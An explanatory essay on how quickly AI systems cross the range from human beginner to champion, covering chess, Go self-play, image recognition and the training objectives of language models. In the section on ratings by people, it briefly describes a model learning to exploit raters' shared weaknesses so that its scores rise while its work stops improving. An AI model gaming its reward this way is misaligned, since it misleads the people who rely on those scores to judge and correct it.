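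When the Deep Blue team planned the hardware to beat Kasparov, it assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. Thompson and colleagues compared ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. They also found that the programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years. Growth at that rate would add about 34 points a year, most of the 37.6 that programs gained each year on average.

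Other estimates of the gain per doubling vary widely. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, gives 30 to 60 Elo points. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a study of how research effort turns into progress, uses a conversion for Stockfish that works out to 99 points. Blass says in the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the gain used to be about 70 points but is now almost nothing for the top programs. No single figure can hold across the whole range of playing strength, because a program that already looks very far ahead gains little from looking slightly further, especially if most of its games end in draws.

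Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were also improving the software over the same sixty years, and any two rising series will correlate. When the paper compares changes instead of levels, a tenfold increase in computing is associated with only 93 more rating points, and computing explains just 3% of the variation. The paper also gives the total growth in chess computing as both a hundred-million-fold and 140-fold. Only the larger figure is consistent with growth of 38% a year since 1957.

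In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) measured how much software contributed by testing how a modern version of Stockfish would do on slower and slower computers. It stayed at Kasparov's level down to about the speed of a 486, a home-computer chip from the mid-1990s, whereas Deep Blue had needed to examine 200 million positions a second. Hippke estimates that the newer software's advantage was equivalent to having roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or slightly more than ten years of progress.

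The 49 years therefore depend partly on how fast chess computing grew. If it had grown tenfold every year instead of every seven years, and each factor of ten had still been worth 242 points, programs would have gained the 2082 points from beginner to Carlsen in under nine years. The range would still have been 2082 points wide, and the line would still have been straight.

The one special effect of human level in chess was on spending, because IBM was willing to pay to beat the world champion. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, Deep Blue and its predecessors went from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, doubling about once a year. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess hardware peaked with the Kasparov matches of 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. This fits the slower progress after 1997 in the third row of the table above. A drop in spending after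 the champion's defeat would slow progress near human level even though chess itself gets no harder there.

Grace raises the possibility that general AI will gain much more from extra hardware than chess programs did. Brain size has a correlation of roughly one third with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. On a logarithmic scale, doubling brain size would be an increase of about seven standard deviations, which would correspond to about two standard deviations in intelligence and might be worth 300 Elo points at chess. If AI gained that much from each doubling of hardware, it would cross the human range in about 15 years at the rate computing historically grew for chess. Grace calls the correlations problematic. The calculation also assumes that a pattern found among people whose brains differ slightly in size would hold for a brain twice as large, which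 is far outside the data.

### Other games and tasks

Most other games took decades too, but the one large image-recognition contest in the record took only a few years.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | program at beginner level, 1957 | higher rating than any human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | program at beginner level, about 1956 | match win over the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
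| StarCraft | programs able to beat a new player, 1998 | win over a leading professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Poker (limit hold 'em) | better than average, 1997 | practically unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Diabetic eye disease | just below specialist level, 1996 | specialist level, 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet pictures | level of an untrained person, 2012 | better than a trained person, 2015 | 3 |

AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion at draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), though the start date is uncertain. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956, and AI Impacts infers that it was at least as good as a beginner, partly because IBM's share price rose when shareholders saw it. The other possible start date is 1962, by which time the program had beaten Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut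 champion four years later. The crossing ended when Marion Tinsley, the best player in history, withdrew through illness after drawing six games with the program Chinook, which never beat him in a match.

In 2007 researchers found a way to play draughts that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. No player can do better against a perfect opponent, and programs reached this limit only 13 years after passing the best human. Tinsley's six draws suggest that he was already close to it. So human level can be near the limit when a task leaves little room for better play.

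*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) had no early results for StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, so its start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The 1998 game was also an earlier version than the one used in the final matches. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. This is high professional level but not superhuman, and the result depends on how quickly the program is allowed to give commands. In 2019 AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

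The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' work. Programmers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginners, and the 18 years therefore cover only the upper part of the human range. Grace estimates that backgammon took about two decades.

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they clear). Specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A 1996 program had 88% and 84%, and Google's 2016 program had 97.5% and 93%.

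Johnson describes this as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart. Nearly all the visible improvement came at the end. Systems from 2007, 2013 and 2016 had specificities between 59% and 77%, with no more than nine points of extra sensitivity to compensate, though they were tested on different sets of images. More recent systems have moved into clinics, where conditions are worse. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a Thai trial in which a program matched specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of the images as too poor to judge.

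ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. In its annual contest, a program had five guesses at what each picture showed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. The program AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The more accurate of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, which another program beat in 2015 with 4.5%.

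Whether progress sped up within the human range on ImageNet depends on how we measure it. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, or 6.5 percentage points a year, and then by 3.6 points a year until 2015. By that measure, progress slowed by almost half. But the proportion of remaining errors eliminated each year rose from about 26% to about 34%. Elo ratings avoid this problem for games, but image labelling has no equivalent.

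### Why the crossing times differ so much

Part of the difference comes from who counts as the best human. Millions of people play chess, and the champion has practised since childhood. Hardly anyone practises labelling ImageNet pictures, so the top of the human range is the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images. If nobody played chess seriously and the best human were rated 1500, today's average, programs would have crossed the human range in about 16 years. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* makes the related point that StarCraft's popularity gives it a supply of extremely talented players.

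The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on who counts as a beginner. A chess beginner knows little more than the rules, but someone who has never seen ImageNet has been recognising dogs and furniture since infancy. This may be why the two records differ so much. Chess programs started at beginner level and took 49 years to pass the champion, while image programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. The image recognition record fits quite well with Yudkowsky's picture of a long approach to human level and a short crossing of the human range. It also fits Alexander's suggestion that this range is narrow for abilities that evolution gave everybody.

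The choice of people also changes the dates. The weakest of AI Impacts' five volunteers scored 74%, about as well as the winning program of 2011, so the crossing would take four years if measured from the bottom of the group instead of the middle. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also gets four years, from 2013 to 2017, by starting at twice the human error rate and ending at half of it. These choices shift the answer by a year or so, far less than the difference between the ImageNet and chess crossing times.

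Crossing times also include years when few people were trying. DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016 and beat Komincz about two years later, although programs had supposedly been at beginner level since 1998. IBM spent about four years on Watson before it beat two of the most successful champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. We can't tell from either project's length how long a team starting from beginner level with the methods of the time would have needed.

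A lack of data can also slow progress. ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and programs passed trained people six years later. Data is easier to get for games because programs can play each other as often as their developers like, while a specialist has to grade every photograph of a retina.

Arithmetic is the usual example of a quick crossing from beginner to champion, but whether it was quick depends on whether we start with the first electronic computer or the first calculating machine. Grace mentions it among the easy or narrow problems that took years rather than decades. ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second, so electronic machines were superhuman at arithmetic from the beginning. But mechanical calculators had existed for three centuries by then, and in 1946 a Japanese abacus user still beat an American soldier with an electric calculator in four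 rounds out of five.

Driving has been slower. Grace thought in 2015 that automatic driving was moving gradually through the range of human skill. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and Waymo, which runs the largest of these services, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on the same roads. But that compares Waymo with the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk or half asleep. The best human drivers are much safer, and it is hard to tell when a machine has passed them because serious crashes are so rare. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death. A fleet would have to drive about three times that far without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than average, and much further to show that it was safer than the best drivers.

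The tasks that researchers have studied are not a random sample, and they make slow crossings of the human range look more typical than they are. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists pages on chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diabetic retinopathy, and four of these five are games. Games are well documented because people compete at them, but competition also produces exceptionally strong champions, which widens the human range and lengthens the crossing. Tasks that machines mastered almost immediately are also less likely to have a history to study.

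There is also a bias the other way, because we can only measure how long AI took to go from beginner to champion at a task once it has done so. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below humans at general manual dexterity, outside a few specific tasks. Tasks like this aren't in the table, and the longer they take, the more their absence lowers the average.

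## Did AI cross the human range in Go in thirty years or in hours?

Go programs took about thirty years to get from beginner level to beating the best human player. In 2017 a single program made the same progress in about a day and a half of training. Both figures are right, but only the thirty years include the time people spent finding a method that worked.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Looking just four moves ahead therefore means evaluating almost four billion positions, so the brute-force search that worked in chess helped little in Go.

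### From the first program to Ke Jie

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts the record in 1968, when Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program. Nobody seems to know how well it played. By 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners, but that date comes from informed guesses from the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki. Early programs rarely entered tournaments, so they had no ratings, and they may have passed beginners well before 1987.

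In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it a head start of 11 stones. It was probably stronger than Alexander suggests when, quoting his own FAQ on Slate Star Codex, he describes the programs of that time as "dumber than heavily-handicapped children". Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs, and each handicap stone makes up for about one rank. If the child was 1 dan, Handtalk played at about 11 kyu, some 19 ranks above a beginner.

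The next big advance was Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006. A program using this method plays out many random games from the current position and spends most of its effort on the moves that win most often. According to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, the method raised programs to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years. In 1997, some people predicted that a computer would need a hundred years to beat a human at Go, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. Shortly before a computer did so, experts still thought it was at least ten years away.

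In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. As with Deep Blue, one match doesn't show who was stronger overall, but in October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke Jie. Grace argues that the new version must have been stronger than Ke Jie unless he would have beaten the old one about nine times in ten. So 2017 is a reasonable date for the end of the crossing.

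The same dates give very different crossing times:

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| better than a beginner, by 1987 | stronger than the best human, 2017 | 30 years or more |
| Handtalk's handicap win, 1997 | win over Lee Sedol, 2016 | about 20 years |
| no even-game win over a professional, September 2015 | win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 6 months |

Only the first row covers the whole human range. The six months cover the stretch from professional to champion, starting just before AlphaGo first played a professional. AlphaGo still improved quickly. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan Hui at 3144 and the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later at 3739, a gain of 595 Elo points. Chess programs took about 16 years to cross a similar gap between professionals and the best human.

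The record in Go, unlike the one in chess, bends clearly upward, at a level well below the best human. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017) puts Crazy Stone, a program from the tree-search generation, at about 1900, some 1,200 points below the first AlphaGo to play a professional. AlphaGo then gained about 120 points a month up to the Lee Sedol match and about 80 a month over the next 14 months, reaching 4858 against Ke Jie. The best human was probably near AlphaGo's level at the time of the Lee Sedol match, and the rate of progress changed only modestly there. A new method, which combined tree search with neural networks, caused the upward bend at the level where the old method had stalled.

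### Self-play, step by step

AlphaGo began by imitating people. DeepMind trained a neural network, a program whose numerical settings (called weights) adjust to fit examples, on 28 million positions from human games. Self-play then improved it. The version that DeepMind announced in October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games to learn from and started with only the rules. Its training, which *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes, went as follows:

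1. The network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of whether the player to move will win.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. The network suggests which moves to explore and judges the positions they lead to. The more often the program explores a move, the more likely it is to play it.
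3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. For every position in the game, the program stores the search's move probabilities and the final result, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its estimates closer to the results.
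6. The new network plays test games against the old one. If it wins at least 55% of them, it replaces the old network and plays the next 25,000 training games.

In symbols, step 5 makes this quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, πₐ is the probability from the search and pₐ is the probability from the network. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. If the network's estimate for a position is 0.2 and the player to move wins, z is 1 and the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If training raises the estimate to 0.6, the term falls to 0.16.

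The loop works because looking ahead makes the program much stronger than the network alone. Plaat puts the difference at around 2,000 Elo points. The network learns to choose the moves the search found, but without looking ahead. The improved network then guides the search to even better moves, which the network learns in turn.

Nothing in the formula refers to people. The reward, z, depends only on who won, and a program that plays itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or the best player in history. To pass the 55% test, a new version must be about 35 Elo points stronger than the previous one, at every level of play. AlphaGo Zero was therefore, as Silver and Hassabis wrote, "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

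AlphaGo Zero's openings came to resemble human play during training and then departed from it. After 10 hours of training, it favoured a weak move in the corner. After 47 hours, it favoured a corner sequence that professionals often play, but it later switched to a variation of its own.

### The rating curve

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals, such as which groups of stones will survive, and after 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. If we count from hour 3 to hour 36, it crossed the human range about 8,000 times as fast as Go programs had between 1987 and 2017.

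Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the curve to estimate the effect of extra computing. It puts the rating at about 2400 at hour 15, roughly that of the 1,000th best human, and about 4000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best human. That is an average gain of 64 points an hour. A straight line between these two points reaches 3744 at hour 36, close to the 3739 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, so the curve seems nearly straight as it passes the best human players.

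Progress slows soon afterwards. The three-day version's final rating was about 4360, judging by its 40–60 loss to AlphaZero, a later program with an estimated rating of 4430. The last 32 hours added only about 360 points, or 11 an hour. Someone looking only at this run might suspect a ceiling just above human level.

DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, and it reached a rating of 5185, about 800 points higher than the shorter run. Its progress slowed too, to about 330 points in the last 19 days, but by then it was far above any human. If human level had caused the flattening, both runs should have flattened at about the same rating. The network's size and the training schedule are more likely causes. During training, DeepMind cut the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Redwood Research warns that such cuts, and a network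 of the wrong size, can also make progress within a run look misleadingly fast.

The hour at which the program passed the best human also depends on how much it searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that AlphaZero, when it explores 800 lines a move, plays at a level between the top 300 humans and slightly superhuman. Exploring 16,000 lines adds about 1,000 rating points. Without any search, the network would cross the human range much later, if at all.

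### Predicting human moves and beating humans

DeepMind also trained a comparison network on human games. It was stronger at first and better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero caught up with it within 24 hours. *alpha go zero comments*, a forum post, notes that the two used the same computing resources. The post's author was surprised, having guessed that learning from scratch would take three months to years.

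The original AlphaGo shows how much predicting human moves can differ from winning. Its network trained on human games chose the expert's move 57% of the time, but without search it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. After one day of self-play it won 85%, an improvement of about 660 Elo points. In AlphaGo Zero, using a single network to both choose moves and judge positions slightly reduced accuracy at predicting moves but made the program about 600 Elo points stronger.

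Human games were still useful. When DeepMind combined the original AlphaGo's network with search, it used the human-trained version, although that version was weaker on its own. Plaat reports that the team guessed this version covered a wider variety of good moves. Copying people gave the program a good start, as it does for language models, but the program needed training on results to get well past them.

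### The time to find a method and the time to run it

Self-play was an old idea by 2017. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) calls reinforcement learning "decades-old", and the backgammon program TD-Gammon had used it to reach world-class tournament level in the 1990s. In 1996 the program NeuroGo learned Go in a similar way but was no better than the ordinary programs of its day. It had neither tree search nor the training techniques that later made large networks practical.

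Even if someone had discovered AlphaGo Zero's whole method in 1987, they would have lacked the computing power to run it. The training took an estimated 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of the late 1980s, could do about 1.9 billion a second at its peak, so it would have needed some five million years.

The number of hours also depends on how many chips the developer uses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after eight hours. But AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play its training games, and a single chip would have needed about four and a half years. Better methods also reduce the computing needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which surpassed an earlier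 self-play program, ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computing. KataGo used fewer than 30 graphics chips for 19 days, while ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 for about two weeks.

The gap between years and hours also appears in chess. Programs took 49 years to cross the human range, but AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish, which was already far above any human, in four hours. The 49 years measure progress across successive programs, while the four hours measure one program's training by self-play.

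The argument for using the thirty-year figure in a forecast about general AI is that the forecast has to cover everything between ordinary human ability and superhuman ability, including discoveries nobody has made yet. Go programs reached amateur level with different methods from the one that took them past the champion. Running Handtalk for longer in 1997 would not have brought it anywhere near Lee Sedol's level. If the first AI with ordinary human ability uses a method that stalls there, its developers may need years to find a better one.

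The argument for using the hours is that most of the thirty years passed before anyone had a method that could cross the whole human range. Experts who expected the slow progress in Go to continue were wrong by about a decade. If developers of general AI already have such a method, the years spent finding one for Go are a poor guide to how long they will need. AI could then cross the human range within a single training run, and the public might never see the intermediate versions.

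Which figure to use therefore depends on whether the method that gets AI to the bottom of the human range can also get it to the top. Someone who doesn't know should probably start from the thirty-year figure, since it includes the risk that progress stalls, and treat the hours as the shortest possible crossing time. Someone confident that the method already exists could instead use the rate at which successive versions of AlphaGo improved, about 1,000 Elo points a year. That is some 25 times the historical rate in chess, and it includes time for redesigning and retraining the program, which the hours figure leaves out.

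### Why Go suits self-play

Go is about as favourable as possible for fast learning. Its rules are exact, so a program can compute the position that follows from any move. Practice requires only computing time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The rules also determine who won, so the result is as reliable between two superhuman players as between two beginners.

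Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum that goes from easy to hard, and points out that in most other tasks the examples aren't sorted by difficulty.

Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, have all these features too, which helps explain why AlphaZero could learn them with nearly the same program. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, and the one trained on chess cannot play Go well. One reader of a review of the AlphaGo Zero paper struggled to think of a real-world example that wasn't a board game and didn't need a lot of work to set up the rules.

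Driving lacks most of these features. An AI can't crash millions of real cars for practice, a simulation may leave out things that matter on real roads, and there is no exact way to score a journey. In medical research, a single trial of a treatment can take years, however fast the computers are. In either field, an AI that learns from results could still take far longer than a day and a half to go from beginner to expert, because it would spend most of that time waiting for results.

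## Does anything in training mark the human level?

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so nothing in its training marked the human level. But language models learn largely from human writing and from people's judgments of their answers, so they could gain little from further training once they reach human level.

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a score. In pretraining, the score measures how well the model predicts text. In reinforcement learning, the score comes either from an automatic check of the model's answer or from people's opinion of that answer. If one of these scores stopped rewarding improvement or became unreliable once models reached human level, that would be a reason to expect progress to slow there.

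### Predicting text and writing it

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token xₜ given the earlier ones. A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 1 bit to the sum, and one assigned 1% adds about 6.6 bits. Doubling the probability of the right token lowers the sum by exactly 1 bit, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is 2 to the power L. A perplexity of 12 means that the model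 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

The formula has no term for human ability. People wrote most of the text, but Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, so a model could learn more from the text than the writers knew. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying.

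Predicting ordinary text is often harder than writing it. The author of a scientific paper ran the experiment and recorded the results, but a model predicting the results section has to infer them. Writers make mistakes without trying, but predicting those mistakes requires knowing what kind each writer tends to make. A writer may have spent days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against the idea that the smartest human writer sets a ceiling on a model's capability.

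Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human". Several readers objected that being human is also an open-ended task that nobody does perfectly, so it means little to compare a perfect score at prediction with an ordinary person's performance at living. Yudkowsky agreed with a reader who read the claim more narrowly, to mean that the prediction task leaves room for improvement above human ability. The narrower claim is correct, but we can't infer from it how far any particular model will get. The improvement also won't necessarily be useful, since a model can lower its loss by learning which words a particular writer misspells.

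### People against models at guessing the next word

People are rather bad at predicting the next token, the task that language models train on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people played a game in which a website revealed a passage one token at a time and they guessed each token before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million weights beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

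The loss depends on probabilities rather than single guesses, so the researchers also tried to estimate human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be real. People did worse than the small GPT-2 by this measure too. The estimate is rough, because players had to choose from 11 preset probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

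The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because tokens are often fragments of words, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have done better because they store more general knowledge than any person does. But storing knowledge is part of the task, and these models were small by today's standards.

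Models passed people at next-token prediction long before they could do most human work. GPT-2 already predicted better than people, though people wrote far more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Models also kept improving after they passed the human score. On a different collection of text, accuracy rose from 48% for a model with 125 million weights to 55% for one with 1.3 billion and 58% for one with 6 billion. The pretraining loss still rewards improvement past the human level, so it won't be the reason if models stall at the human level of reasoning or science.

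### Rewards for correct answers

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as positive if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. The checker might compare a number with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not a human could have found it.

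In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in this way. They gave it no human solutions to copy, because they thought such examples would cap its performance. The model answers each question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the 4 correct answers more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. How much it learns therefore depends on its own success rate, which has no fixed relation to a human's.

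During reinforcement learning, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6%, below the average human competitor's score, to 77.9%, far above it. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch, the model had already learned from human text in pretraining, but its reinforcement learning used no worked solutions.

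Human ability can still limit this kind of training, since someone has to supply hard problems and a reliable way to mark them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Its score looked lower at first, but when the physicists checked several answers marked wrong, they found that Astra had been right each time and their own solutions contained errors. Training with the original answer key would have penalised correct answers to those problems.

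Some checks don't require anyone to have solved the problem first. Anybody can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof that no mathematician has thought of. Where such checks exist, the reward stays reliable however good the model gets.

### Ratings by people

For tasks like writing an essay or giving advice, developers have often relied on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r:

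P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the same kind of curve that turns Elo ratings into expected results, with answers in place of players. The language model then trains to produce answers that score highly.

The scores are only as good as the raters' judgement. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be better, and a rater picks the better one 90% of the time. Each comparison then gives about 0.53 bits of information about which answer is better. If the answers become so advanced that the rater is right only 60% of the time, each comparison gives about 0.03 bits, so developers need about 18 times as many comparisons to learn the same amount. At 50%, the ratings contain no information about quality.

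More ratings help only if the raters' mistakes are random. If the raters share a weakness, such as preferring confident answers or overlooking the same subtle error, the model will learn in training to exploit it. Its scores can then keep rising after its work stops improving.

Human ratings are therefore the only score that becomes less reliable near a human level. But that level is set by people's ability to judge work, which is often higher than their ability to produce it. Many people can recognize a good novel without being able to write one. Developers can also hire experts or give raters more time and better tools. All this raises the level at which ratings fail, by different amounts for different tasks, but it doesn't remove the problem.

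### The imitation plateau

The best argument for a slowdown at human level is about the supply of examples. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in the days of GPT-3 that AI might reach an "imitation plateau". Kosoy assumes that an AI can learn something fully only if it has enough computing power to model it. The world is far more complicated than a human mind, so an AI might learn to imitate human thinking, and gain much of human competence that way, long before it could learn to cope with the world directly.

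Such an AI could do many people's jobs while lacking something humans use to learn new things for themselves. It might be somewhat superhuman, because developers could run it faster than a person thinks or have it imitate people on their best days. But giving it more computing power would only make it better at imitating people. To make it much more capable, researchers would have to find what it lacks.

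Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, applied a similar argument to the language models of 2025. Pretraining takes a model from random weights to roughly human ability within months, and developers mostly need to supply text and computing power. The internet has plenty of examples of ordinary thinking, but examples of how the most capable people think are much harder to assemble. Ruthenis argued that progress beyond the human level therefore depends on researchers finding one improvement after another, which could take years or decades.

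If Ruthenis is right, the human range could be as narrow as Yudkowsky drew it, and language models could be crossing it slowly only because their progress has slowed. Ruthenis still expects AI that doesn't depend on imitating people to cross it quickly.

In the original discussion, another participant argued that AI systems able to do human jobs faster than humans could speed up AI research itself. Kosoy agreed that the plateau could therefore be rather short, but thought data might still be a bottleneck. Examples of average work might be enough to automate many jobs, but good examples of AI research would be scarcer, because few people do it well and it requires long stretches of coherent thought.

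### A model that outplayed its teachers

A model trained to imitate people can exceed their level. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. Lichess has its own rating scale, so these numbers aren't comparable with the ratings of grandmasters and chess programs. The models learned only to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

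Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels of strength. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

This worked only when the models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a different move. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.5, it plays the top move 66% of the time, and at 0.001, the setting used for the best results, it plays that move practically every time.

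A simple piece of algebra shows why temperature matters. Suppose a model copies k players perfectly, so that in any position it plays each move as often as the players do on average. If R is the expected quality of play, then

R(model) = (1/k) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)

A model that chooses each move as often as the players do will perform at their average, so it can't be better than the best player. It can be better if it always chooses the most popular move, because this works like a vote among the players. If each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, the best move will be the most popular, and the model will play it every time, although no player does.

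In the games, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came in a small number of positions where one bad move could do a lot of damage. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

A vote removes mistakes only if the players make different ones. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve on its teachers because their mistakes were too similar. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group, and suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, whereas a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. The study doesn't rule out another possible explanation, that a small model playing without a board can't get much above 1500 whatever games it learns from.

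Either way, voting can only make a model play the best moves that people already play often. The researchers warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The chess study is therefore compatible with a plateau somewhat above the level of the typical person in the data.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found other ways for a model to surpass its sources. It had simulated experts write about a world of fictional people and places, making mistakes about facts they didn't know. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right. Real writing has some of this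 structure, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. This helps explain why a chatbot can know more subjects than any one person.

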